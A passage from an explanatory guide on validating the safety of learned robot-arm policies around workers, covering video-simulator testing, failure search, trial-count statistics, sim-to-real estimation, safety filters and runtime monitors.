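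### Testing inside a video simulator

The searches described so far use conventional simulators, where someone has to model every lid, sleeve and stapler. People and soft objects are especially hard to model well. A video simulator learns from recordings how scenes look and change, so a tester can start from a photograph of the real table.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They further trained Veo 2, a network that generates videos from text, on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes the current camera images and the robot's next poses and generates the images that would follow. The policy under test, a VLA for a two-armed robot, receives those images and chooses the robot's next movements. This cycle repeats for eight seconds, so the test is closed-loop even though no physical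 arm moves.

The team created unfamiliar scenes by having an image-editing program add an object to the overhead camera's picture or change the background. Another version of Veo then generated matching pictures for the other three cameras. The team also recreated the edited scenes on real tables, as closely as it could, and ran the same policies there. In all, the team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials.

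In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. The team then used the most successful version to compare four kinds of change to the scene. The simulator correctly predicted that extra objects would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. That is weak evidence by itself, because four unrelated pairs of numbers would reach 0.86 about one time in 14. But the ranking errors were small. The worst error for each condition involved real success rates that differed, on average, by only 6 percentage points.

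The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. A language model screened the proposed scenes and kept those that contained a hazard, were ambiguous, and required the robot to use both the picture and the instruction to stay safe. One scene showed a person's hand near a red block. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the policy moved the gripper towards the block and touched the hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it. The robot also behaved unsafely when the team set up these scenes with real props.

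For a tester, the red-block case is the most important result in the study. The simulator exposed a policy's assumption that no person was present, without putting anyone at risk, and a physical test confirmed it. But the team presents these cases as examples and doesn't report how often the simulator predicted danger where there was none or missed real danger. The trials behind the accuracy figures measured whether the robot completed its task, so they don't establish how accurately the simulator predicts contact with a person.

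Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator can simulate contact incorrectly, especially with small objects. They show a video in which an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling another. A tester therefore has to consider that the simulator might also make a finger disappear.

The videos are also limited to eight seconds. At 40 entries an hour, a hand enters every 90 seconds on average, so a tester would have to start most videos with a hand already at the edge of the table. The tester then controls the first image and the policy controls the robot's arms, but the network determines how the hand moves. If the network usually generates hands that withdraw, the test will be too easy.

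### Steering the video towards a failure

The same arm movement can end well or badly by chance. An open bag of coffee beans dropped onto a table may spill or land upright. A video simulator that generates one future for each movement may show only the safe landing. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search deliberately for the bad outcome.

The method works with diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into a video by removing the noise step by step. If the starting images and the robot's movements are fixed, the noise alone determines the video, so searching for a bad outcome means searching for the noise that produces it. In the study's robot-arm simulator, the noise consists of 57,600 numbers.

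The tester describes the event in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". The simulator generates a video, and a second network that takes video and text as input estimates whether the event happens in it. The event's score is

log p(yes) − log p(no).

The method calculates how to change the video to raise this score, adjusts the noise accordingly and generates a new video. In the robot experiments, it made ten adjustments. Unusual noise produces unrealistic videos, so a second term in the score keeps the noise statistically similar to the random noise the simulator was trained on. The probability term in adaptive stress testing has the same purpose.

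The team checked the second term on a simulated car that randomly turned the wrong way one time in five. Because they had written the car's rules of motion, they could calculate which of 5,000 drives might enter a forbidden area. Steering the simulator found most of the drives that could go wrong and raised few false alarms. Steering it without the plausibility term also generated many failures that could not happen.

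The team collected 100 recordings of real robot arms failing at six tasks and gave the simulator only the first images and the robot's movements. Steering raised the share of failures that appeared in the generated videos from 54 to 94 per cent. This figure alone doesn't rule out false alarms, because all 100 recordings showed failures and a method that always predicted failure would have scored 100 per cent. The examples are reassuring, though, because the simulator generated a spill from an open coffee bag but not from a closed one or from a bag of sticky sweets.

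There is also indirect evidence that the predicted failures were informative. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 40 successful demonstrations per task, but gave little weight to those that ended in failure in the simulator. The resulting policy succeeded in 71 per cent of real trials, compared with 39 per cent for a policy trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights.

At the packing table, a tester could steer the simulation towards "the robot arm touches the hand". But the arm's movements are fixed in advance in these tests, so the results would include contacts that the policy might have avoided by retreating. The tester would have to repeat each test that ended in contact in a closed loop. The method is also slow, since current simulators need several minutes per video. If each scene needed ten adjustments and each adjustment took three minutes, searching 200 scenes would take 100 hours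 on one machine.

### When the simulator contains the same false assumption

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a simulator may rest on the same false assumption as the robot. Seo and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they steered two versions of a driving simulator towards collisions, one trained on recordings that included crashes and one trained on recordings that did not. The version trained without crashes could not generate a collision even with steering, and it matched the requested event less well than the other version did without steering.

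Suppose a team trains a video simulator on the packing robot's recordings, few of which contain a person and none of which shows the arm hitting one. The team then searches the simulator for cases where the arm hits a person's hand and finds none. The policy may be safe, or the simulator may be unable to generate the contact. The team can't tell which from the search, because the policy and the simulator learned from the same data.

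Conventional simulators have the problem in other forms. When an algorithm controls the simulated person, she doesn't automatically step back, so the search can test the assumption that people will yield. But she can make only the movements somebody has programmed. The study of six workplaces included 36 movements, none of them crouching, and simulated only one person. In the mobile-robot study, the simulator gave the controller the person's exact position and heading, so a search could not have found a failure caused by a missed detection.

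A tester can look for several of these shared assumptions directly:

| What happens in the simulator | What it can hide | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| People always withdraw from the arm | The robot relies on people to make room | Force the simulated hand to stay where it is |
| People follow a script, as in HARP-Bench | The robot mishandles a hand that hesitates or turns back | Replay the recorded hand movements of real workers |
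| A hand vanishes when a lid hides it | The robot crosses the zone while the hand is hidden | Film a real hand behind a lid and see whether the simulated one comes out again |
| The robot receives the person's exact position | The detector misses dark gloves | Remove detections in long runs, as measured with real people |

A simulator's inaccuracy matters mainly when the search finds nothing. If a search finds a contact and the tester reproduces it on the real robot with a dummy, the danger is real, however crude the simulator was. If it finds no contact, the result is only as good as the simulator and the share of behaviours the search covered. Huck and colleagues say that their method can find violations but cannot guarantee safety.

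Making the simulator more detailed does not solve this. Huck explains in his thesis that a more detailed simulation has more possible sequences, so a search covers a smaller share of them. He instead searches a simplified model exhaustively, then simulates in detail only the sequences that looked dangerous. This method outperformed the guided search overall, though not in every case. But if the simplified model leaves out the raised lid, even an exhaustive search will miss the hand behind the lid.

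### Checking the simulator against the real robot

The quickest way to check the simulator is to replay failures that have already happened. For the accident in which the packing robot pushed the worker's hand against a box, the team would give the simulator the first images and the recorded movements of the arm and, if the simulator allows it, the hand. If the simulation shows no contact, it is leaving out something that contributed to the accident. Real accidents are few, so the team should add near misses and contacts with a dummy. None of these recordings should come from the simulator's training data, because the simulator may have memorised them.

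The team can also test the search by planting a failure, as Huck and colleagues did. For the planted failure, the team can reuse the paired tests' recording of the arms working alone. If the search can't find a way for those arms to hit a simulated hand, it won't find subtler failures either.

The next check compares predicted results with real ones, and it has to compare the rates themselves as well as how they rank the policies. Suppose the simulator predicts contact in 1, 2 and 3 per cent of entries for three policies, and the real figures are 5, 10 and 15 per cent. The correlation is 1 and the simulator identifies the safest policy, but the real contact rates are five times the predicted ones. These predictions could be good enough for choosing a policy but useless for deciding whether to put it next to a worker.

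Finally, the team has to count both kinds of error, which means running some scenes on the real robot that the simulator considers safe. In an invented example, the team simulates 200 scenes and the simulator predicts contact in 40. The team runs all 40 with a dummy, together with 60 chosen at random from the other 160:

| Simulator's prediction | Real contact | No real contact |
|---|---|---|
| Contact (40 scenes run) | 28 | 12 |
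| No contact (60 of 160 scenes run) | 3 | 57 |

Twelve of the 40 warnings were false alarms. The team also ran 60 of the 160 scenes the simulator had rated safe, and 3 of them, or 5 per cent, led to contact. That suggests about 8 dangerous scenes in the full 160, though the sample is compatible with anything from 3 to about 20. Adding the 28 correct warnings gives about 36 dangerous scenes in total, of which the simulator missed roughly 8, or 22 per cent. If the team had run only the 40 scenes with warnings, it would have seen the false alarms but none of the misses, and concluded that the simulator was, if anything, too cautious.

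A false alarm takes the team a few minutes to check with a dummy, while a missed failure may not show up until a worker's hand is on the table. So it is reasonable to set the simulator's warning threshold low and accept more false alarms. The team should also look at what the missed scenes have in common. If all three involve a raised lid, searching longer in the same simulator is unlikely to help, and the team has to test every scene with a lid on the real table.

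## Testing on the real robot, and how many trials are enough

The packing robot's team has to run trials with the real arms, whatever the simulation found. It starts with tests in which a failure can damage only a dummy, and brings in people once it knows how hard the arms can hit.

### From props to volunteers

| Stage | What is within reach of the arms | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Props | Goods, boxes and fixed dummies with force sensors | Every stop works each time the team triggers it, and contacts at the speed planned for volunteers stay within the force and pressure limits |
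| Moving dummy | A dummy arm that a machine pushes into the workspace while the robot works at full speed | The robot gets through the planned number of entries for every row of the register without a failure |
| Volunteers | Informed adults, with the arms at reduced speed and an independent stop | The robot gets through the planned entries without a failure, at reduced speed and then at each higher speed |

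Props replace anything that could hurt someone if a test goes wrong. *HazardArena* (2026) tests whether VLAs carry out dangerous instructions. For its trials on a real arm, the researchers disconnected a power strip from the mains, left a cigarette unlit and used a soft mannequin in place of a baby. A supervisor kept an emergency stop within reach. The researchers also recorded trials in which the arm began a dangerous motion and then stalled. The packing team should record such trials too, because an arm that stalls on its way to a dummy hand may not stall the next time.

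In the second stage, a machine should move the dummy arm. If a person moved it with a pole, the cameras would show that person too, and the policy might respond to the person instead of the dummy.

Volunteers need more protection than a supervisor with a stop button. If the supervisor takes 0.6 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.4 to stop, an arm moving at half a metre a second travels up to 50 centimetres in that time, or up to 10 if it moves at a tenth of a metre a second. The robot therefore also needs an automatic stop, such as joint sensors that cut the power on contact, whatever the policy commands.

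Running the arm slowly makes the test easier, because the policy receives more images per centimetre of movement. A run without failures at low speed is therefore weak evidence that the policy will work at full speed. The team has to raise the speed in steps and repeat the force measurements before each increase.

Song and colleagues worked with real people throughout, and some of their policies collided with participants. They kept an emergency stop available at all times, gave safety briefings before each session and restricted loose accessories. Participants worked for 45 minutes, then rested for 15. All of them were employees and might have found it hard to refuse, so the consent form guaranteed that refusing would not affect their evaluations. Participants could also contact an ethics reviewer outside their reporting line. A worker at the packing table depends on her employer in the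 same way and needs similar guarantees.

Volunteers who know about the risks will probably reach more carefully than workers who are late with an order. The team can reduce this effect by giving the volunteers a realistic packing target and not telling them which version of the policy is running. The people who judge the videos shouldn't know either. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and how researchers test them, describes a protocol with blind trials and a random order of policies.

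### What a dummy leaves out

A dummy hand at room temperature may not show up on a thermal camera, and a sensor that responds to the electrical properties of the body may miss a plastic hand. Smooth plastic also reflects light differently from skin, and a dummy arm on a rail has no shoulder or face behind it. If the policy learned to retreat from a whole person leaning forward, it may ignore the dummy but still respond to a worker. The opposite error is more dangerous because it makes the policy look safer than it is. For example, a bright pink hand on a rail may be easier to detect than a real hand in a dark sleeve.

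The team can check for both errors with the drives switched off. The policy still calculates its next movements, so the team can put a real hand and then the dummy in the same place and compare the movements it calculates for each. If the policy would pull the gripper back 3 centimetres for the hand but only 0.4 for the dummy, the dummy is a poor substitute. This comparison covers only the policy's next few movements, because the arms don't carry them out and the images don't change in response.

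Like the avatars in HARP-Bench, the dummy doesn't react when an arm comes towards it. Volunteers can show some real reactions at low speed. At higher speeds, the team can program the dummy with hand movements recorded from people, but those movements won't adjust to what the arm does during the test.

### Measuring a contact

The team measures how hard the arm hits by putting a device that records force and pressure where a body part would be. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes the methods for professional use in industry and services, and treats impacts separately from pinching and crushing. It supports ISO 10218-2 and ISO/TS 15066, the source of the limits for each body part.

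Force and pressure need separate limits because the same force does more damage on a smaller area. Suppose the limits for a trapped hand are 140 newtons and 200 newtons per square centimetre. An arm that presses with 100 newtons is within the force limit. If it presses through a flat pad of 4 square centimetres, the average pressure is 25 newtons per square centimetre, which is also within the limit. If it presses through the corner of a stapler, with an area of 0.4 square centimetres, the average pressure is 250 newtons per square centimetre, and the robot fails the pressure limit. The team therefore has to measure with the items the gripper will hold.

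The ISO document doesn't cover friction, shearing, or hazards such as falls, electricity and chemicals. It also doesn't specify how to identify dangerous contacts. Since a learned policy has no list of paths to check, the packing team can start with the contacts found in simulation and with the moving dummy. At each contact point, the team should measure at the highest speed the controller allows, because the robot may later move faster than it did in the recorded run.

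### How much a clean record proves

A robot can pass every test and still be dangerous, because a rare failure usually won't occur during a given test. Wagner (2017), in *Implications of robot motion planning on testing and validation*, points out that a robot with probabilistic behaviour may fail a test it has already passed. He argues that testers should check whether the failure rate is as low as assumed in the safety argument, which takes many more tests.

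The necessary number follows from a short calculation. If each entry independently has a probability p of ending in contact, the probability of n clean entries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which such a long clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 entries, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But if it were above the limit, a test of n entries would produce at least one contact more than 95 per cent of the time.

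| Clean entries | 95 per cent upper limit | Contacts not excluded at 320 entries a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 per cent | 45 a shift |
| 43 | 6.7 per cent | 22 a shift |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent | 3 a shift |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1 every three shifts |
| 240,000 | 0.00125 per cent | 1 a year |

Song and colleagues ran 20 trials per condition, so even a perfect score could not have ruled out a failure rate of up to 13.9 per cent per trial. In waste sorting, π0.5's 43 entries without contact do not rule out a contact rate of up to 6.7 per cent. At the packing table, 300 entries without contact would take almost a whole shift of normal work and would still not rule out about three contacts in every later shift.

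To show that the robot hits the worker at most once a year, the team would have to lower the limit to one hit in 80,000 entries. That takes about 240,000 entries without a hit, or three years of production. A machine that pushed in a dummy arm every 20 seconds, day and night, could finish in eight weeks, but it would mostly repeat the same few situations.

A short run of trials without a collision can still help compare two designs. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a robot with a safety shield, which overrides dangerous motions, had no collisions in 18 real episodes. Without the shield, it collided in 27.8 per cent of episodes, which would be 5 out of 18. If the two designs were equally safe, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded group only about 2 per cent of the time, so the shield probably helped. But 18 episodes without a collision don't rule out a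 collision rate of up to 15.3 per cent.

The team has to choose the number of entries before it starts. If a policy hits the hand in 5 per cent of entries, it has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 59 entries without a contact. If the team changes nothing after a failure and repeats the test, up to four attempts in all, it has an 18 per cent chance of getting a clean run. After a contact, the team should find and correct the cause, then start counting from zero, because the earlier entries tested the robot before the correction. The team can plan to allow one contact, but it then needs 473 entries instead of about 300 to support a limit of 1 per cent on the contact rate.

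Published tests of robot policies are much too small for validating a robot that works around people. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit evaluations of robot arms to between 10 and 60 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends about 100 real trials to report a single success rate, which gives a margin of error of at most ten percentage points. That margin is adequate for a success rate of 70 per cent, but 100 entries without a contact leave an upper limit of 3 per cent on the contact rate, or almost ten contacts a shift.

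### Why 300 entries may count as ten

The formula requires independent entries, and repeated entries by one person are not independent, for the same reason that successive camera frames aren't. If the policy retreats from her once, it will probably retreat from her again.

The 43 clean waste-sorting entries all came from one person wearing black, in one room, with five arrangements of the rubbish. Song and colleagues also tried the task with a nature scene behind the workspace, and the policy again had no collisions in 20 trials. But the table was the same, and they say the test does not show that the behaviour would transfer to an entirely new environment.

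Statisticians estimate the loss of information with an effective sample size. If each person makes m entries and the correlation between results from the same person is r, then n entries are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose ten people make 30 entries each at the packing table and r is 0.2. The 300 entries are then worth about 44, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to 6.6 per cent. If r is 1, so that the robot either always hits a given person or never does, the 300 entries are worth only ten. The test would then leave open that the robot hits up to 26 per cent of workers.

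*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same reasoning to objects a robot has not handled before. The number of different objects matters, not the number of trials. Similarly, to show that the robot endangers fewer than 5 per cent of new workers, the team would need to test it with 59 different people and see no failures, however many times each one reached in.

The team can't calculate r from a record without contacts, because all the results are the same. It can use the closest distance between arm and hand instead. If that distance is consistently around 25 centimetres for one person and around 12 for another, results depend heavily on the person, and the team should recruit more people rather than ask each person for more entries.

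Rooms, lighting and product batches cause the same problem. The team can spread its entries over several days, restart the robot each day and vary the goods, but 300 entries at one table are still evidence only about that table.

### Matching the mix at the site

A clean total can also hide a situation that the team hardly tested. Suppose one entry in ten at the site involves a dark glove and one in 100 happens behind a raised lid. The team records 300 clean entries, but most are with bare hands because those are quickest to run:

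| Situation | Entries per shift | Clean test entries | 95 per cent upper limit | Contacts a shift not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand in view | 285 | 280 | 1.1 per cent | 3.0 |
| Dark glove | 32 | 15 | 18.1 per cent | 5.8 |
| Hand behind a lid | 3 | 5 | 45.1 per cent | 1.4 |

Based on the total of 300, the limit seemed to be about three contacts a shift, but the test does not rule out nearly six from gloves alone. Adding up the last column would overstate the overall limit, because all three rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once.

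It makes sense to test dangerous situations more often than they occur, provided that the team corrects for this afterwards. If wₛ is the share of real entries in situation s and pₛ is the contact rate the team measured there, the overall rate is

p = Σ wₛpₛ.

Suppose the team tests each of the three situations 100 times with a dummy and records 0, 1 and 10 contacts. The raw rate is 11 in 300, or 3.7 per cent. Weighting each situation by how often it occurs at the site gives 0.10 × 1 per cent plus 0.01 × 10 per cent, or 0.2 per cent, which is still about one contact every one and a half shifts. The team has to get these weights by counting at the site, and must recount when the work changes.

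The same correction matters when a program chooses the trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose up to 100 real trials that vary the camera viewpoint, table height and object position. Choosing informative trials can save time, but a plain average of their results won't measure how well the robot performs on an ordinary day at work.

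Some much stronger safety figures also depend on the mix. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts where a person's joints will be and lets the robot move only if it can stop before reaching them. The paper reports fewer than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below even one failure per million hours through failure-free running alone would take about three million hours, or more than 340 years, at 95 per cent confidence.

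But Thumm and colleagues limit the claim to their test distribution, in which a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If a person were there for the whole hour and the risk grew in proportion, the bound would rise 26-fold to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. They also assume that a single person is present throughout the prediction, and defer the case of people entering and leaving to future work. At the packing table, the worker's hand enters and leaves 40 times an hour, so the figure would not apply even if the hand's total time in the workspace were short.

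### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Since real trials are slow, several teams have tried to replace some of them with simulated ones without inheriting the simulator's errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of scenes both on the real robot and in simulation, then run many more in simulation alone. In the simpler version of their method, the estimate of real performance is

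(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ.

Here Yᵢ is the real result in paired scene i, fᵢ is the simulated result in the same scene, and fⱼ is the result in one of the N additional simulated scenes. The formula corrects for the simulator's average error in the paired scenes. If the simulated robot averages 0.60 over 700 additional scenes, and the real robot averages 0.08 less than the simulated one over the 60 paired scenes, the estimate is 0.52.

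The saving in real trials depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual scenes. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, control variates, which gives simulated results more weight the more closely they track the real ones. Even with unlimited simulation, the share of real trials saved is at most the square of the correlation between simulated and real results. That limit is about half the trials at a correlation of 0.7 and 1 per cent at 0.1.

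| Study | What the robot did | Paired trials | Correlation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues | Diffusion Policy moved various objects to a plate | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25 per cent of real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues | π0 moved objects to a box from four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20 per cent |
| Badithela and colleagues | The same task from three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
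| *Sim2Val* | A car passed other vehicles at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real trials |
| *Sim2Val* | A four-legged robot followed speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

The car's simulator reconstructed past drives under the same driving policy, which helps explain the near-perfect correlation. A packing team that simulates new hand movements should expect a correlation closer to those for the robot arms. For the four-legged robot, the researchers used some of the paired trials to train a small model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, which reduced the number of paired trials needed from 200 to 145, not counting those used to train the model.

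π0's third starting position is less important than the fourth one, which the researchers left out of the smaller test. That position was difficult both in reality and in simulation. Without it, π0 mostly succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. This is a problem for validation, because a policy that is good enough to consider deploying will also succeed nearly everywhere.

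Both methods require the team to draw its scenes independently from the mix of situations at the site. *Sim2Val* acknowledges that real data often over-represents interesting or dangerous scenes, and that its method estimates average performance rather than rare, severe outcomes. The two methods also differ in how firm a guarantee they offer. Badithela and colleagues calculate intervals that remain valid for small samples. When they tried control variates in a comparison of two simulators, the resulting intervals contained the true average less reliably as they added simulated trials.

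A team can use simulation more freely when choosing between policies. *AnyRank* (2026) allocates real trials to the policies that are hardest to tell apart, and can use simulated results to decide where to start. It needed up to 50 per cent fewer real trials than other statistically rigorous methods. If the simulator is wrong, the method saves fewer trials, but the guarantee on the ranking still holds. Measuring distance instead of contact can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which testers established a difference between policies in 18 trials using graded scores, compared with 80 when they recorded only success or failure.

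None of these savings makes 240,000 entries practical. The real contact rate can't exceed the simulated contact rate plus the rate of contacts that the simulator misses, but only real trials can put a limit on the rate of missed contacts. Suppose the team runs 300 paired entries and finds no real contact that the simulator failed to predict. By the same formula as before, the simulator could still miss contacts in up to 1 per cent of entries, or about three a shift. Even ten million simulated entries without a contact would not lower that figure.

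## Independent protection and the decision to deploy

After 300 entries without a contact, the packing robot could still be hitting the worker about three times a shift. The team has no practical way to run the 240,000 entries that would support a limit of one contact a year, so it has to rely on the safety layer to meet that limit. The layer can slow or stop the arms whatever the policy commands, so it may prevent contacts whose cause nobody has found. How many it prevents depends on whether it works when the policy fails, which a certificate for the layer alone does not show.

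### What a stop can make up for

Retraining corrects only the causes of failure the team already knows about, while a laser scanner wired to the brakes works the same way whether the policy failed to detect a dark glove, received a frozen image or never learned to retreat.

Manufacturers usually certify such scanners to a performance level under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls. Level d, a common requirement for robots, means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. For the packing robot, which works 2,000 hours a year, that is less than one failure in 500 years. But this rate covers only failures of the device, so it excludes a hand passing undetected above the scanning plane, even if this happens every shift.

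Some injuries happen even when the safety layer detects the person in time. A stop does not open a gripper that has closed on a finger, and an arm that stops while pressing a hand against a box may keep pressing. Cutting the power can also make a two-legged robot fall. A safety engineer quoted by Mint warns that a humanoid "can fall over and crush you", and some models weigh nearly 200 pounds. The safety layer therefore has to bring a two-legged robot into a stable posture before switching anything off.

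At the packing table, the scanner could slow the arms when a hand comes near, instead of stopping them. If the arms slow from 0.5 to 0.1 metres a second for two seconds at each of the 40 entries, the robot loses about a minute an hour. The arms could still hit the hand, but at a speed for which the team has measured the contact force.

### Filters that correct the policy's commands

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes each command as little as it can while keeping the arm clear of obstacles. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the arm is safe and zero at the limit. In the simplest case, h is the distance between the arm and a hand, minus a margin. If v₀ is the velocity the policy commands, the filter looks for the velocity v that

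minimises ‖v − v₀‖² while keeping dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The condition requires that the gap shrink no faster than α times its size. With α = 2 per second, the arm may approach a still hand at 0.6 metres a second when the gap is 30 centimetres, and at 0.2 metres a second when it is 10 centimetres. If the hand is moving towards the arm at 1 metre a second and the gap is 10 centimetres, the arm has to back away at 0.8 metres a second. If the arm can back away at only 0.5 metres a second, no command satisfies the condition.

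The filter in *VLPSA* covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its software builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors and calculates h from the map. The team compared it with VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the gripper end of the arm, in 1,600 simulated attempts per method on SafeLIBERO, a set of tasks with obstacles. The table gives percentages of attempts:

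| | π0.5 alone | With VLSA | With VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 |
| Task completed | 49.1 | 68.1 | 55.5 |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3 | 54.4 | 52.1 |

VLPSA cut collisions to a third of VLSA's, but it did not complete more tasks safely. About 39 per cent of its attempts avoided a collision but left the task unfinished, compared with 19 per cent for VLSA. In one group of tasks, the policy often kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Stalling is better for a worker than a collision, but the owner of a robot that stalls that often will be tempted to loosen the filter.

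The remaining 8.8 per cent of collisions happened with noise-free simulated sensors. The filter's guarantee holds only if the map contains the obstacle. On the real arm, the software deliberately clears the map around the object to be picked up and around the place where it should go, since otherwise the filter would keep the gripper away from both. A hand resting on a stapler could disappear from the map along with the stapler. The filter might therefore help least with the register row "Nobody is holding the item the robot grips". The team also had a person and a ball repeatedly get in the real arm's way while it completed two tasks. The arm kept clear of both, but the team presents this as a demonstration and doesn't report how many times they got in its way.

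*VLPSA* mostly tested stationary obstacles. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* describes a filter that tracks one moving object and protects the gripper, wrist and forearm. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent of attempts, averaged over six conditions, five of which had a moving object. On a small real arm, it reduced contacts from 11 in 16 attempts to 3 in 16.

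When no command satisfies this filter's condition, the filter carries out the policy's original command, so it provides no protection when the danger is greatest. A filter for the packing table should at least brake in that case. A tester should ask what a filter does when it has no solution, then create that case by moving a dummy hand towards the arm faster than the arm can retreat. This filter also relies on a language model to name the object to avoid, and in 6 of 624 attempts a wrong name led it to guard the wrong object. The average collision rate did not reveal these errors.

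### Interventions that lead the policy astray

A policy trained on direct paths has seen few of the positions a filter may push it into. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect on a real arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path. They trained each VLA on 200 demonstrations per task and ran every combination 20 times. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed the task:

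| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 30 | 45 | 35 | 70 |
| Direct paths, with filter | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Paths around obstacles, with filter | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

The robot collided in every attempt without the filter and in none of 240 attempts with it. However, with the filter on, π0.5 rarely finished the task unless its demonstrations included other ways of doing it. Recording these alternatives did not require an obstacle, so a team can do it without knowing which hazards the robot will meet.

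Better demonstrations did not make the filter unnecessary. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, π0.5 avoided collisions in 65 to 80 per cent of sponge attempts with familiar obstacles and in 35 to 50 per cent with unfamiliar ones.

None of the obstacles was a person, and a worker has to anticipate the arm's movements. After the filter pushes the packing robot's arm aside, the policy may make the arm approach again from an odd angle, drop what it is holding or hover over the worker's box. The filter may prevent contact throughout, but the worker can no longer guess where the arm will go next. The team therefore has to repeat the paired tests with the filter switched on, because the robot will be deployed with the filter and the earlier results cover only the policy alone.

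### Recognising danger and choosing a safer motion

Some filters avoid pushing the policy off course by letting it propose several motions and picking the safest. They need a model to predict what each motion would do. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, first used an exact copy of the simulator, the best model available in a simulated test. Whenever the policy's first proposal would break a safety rule, the filter simulated 15 others and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all of them were unsafe, it also tried lifting the arm. The share of safe attempts rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on two sets of benchmarks.

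Bolla then replaced the simulator with learned critics, networks that estimate the risk of a proposed motion. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.778 and 0.864 at telling dangerous cases from safe ones across all situations, but only 0.551 to 0.560 at ranking the motions available at a single moment. A critic that never saw the proposed motion did as well as any other across all situations, so a high overall score can come entirely from recognising dangerous moments. At the packing table, such a critic would warn whenever a hand was near, whether the arm was advancing or retreating, so it could be used to trigger a stop but not to decide where to move.

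On one benchmark, in 43 per cent of the cases where π0.5's first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe. Lifting the arm whenever the first proposal looked dangerous, without ranking the others, came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full method on the two benchmarks where Bolla tried it. A simple predesigned motion may therefore be more useful than choosing among the policy's proposals, though the lift must also be safe for anyone leaning over the table.

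A median error of 3.18 millimetres in the position of objects removed 70 per cent of the gain on one benchmark and 34 per cent on another. Robots around people can probably tolerate larger errors, because one of the benchmark rules counted pushing any object more than 5 millimetres as a violation, while a rule for people might be to stay 20 centimetres from a hand. The critics also had few useful examples, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 training situations offered both safe and unsafe motions. The exact method is too slow for a real robot in any case. When it found a problem, it needed 5 to 8 seconds on average to plan a quarter of a second of movement.

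### Monitors for unfamiliar situations

A runtime monitor raises an alarm when the robot seems to be heading for failure, but does not change the robot's commands. One common kind uses the VLA's internal activations to calculate a risk score at each moment. Engineers set the alarm threshold from earlier successful runs, for instance so that only 5 per cent of them would have triggered it. This controls the false-alarm rate if new runs resemble the earlier ones, but it does not measure how many failures the monitor will miss.

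Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, found such monitors less reliable when the scene or the wording of the instruction changed. Adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions to the monitor's data helped in simulation and on a real arm. The table uses the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over nine thresholds on the real arm:

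| Monitor | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| With altered scenes and instructions | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm in every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

For π0, an alarm that was always on scored higher than either monitor. Such an alarm scores well when most runs fail and would be useless at work, but the comparison shows that these monitors are far from being protective devices. They also predict only task failures, so they would not be expected to react to an arm that hits a worker while packing every stapler correctly.

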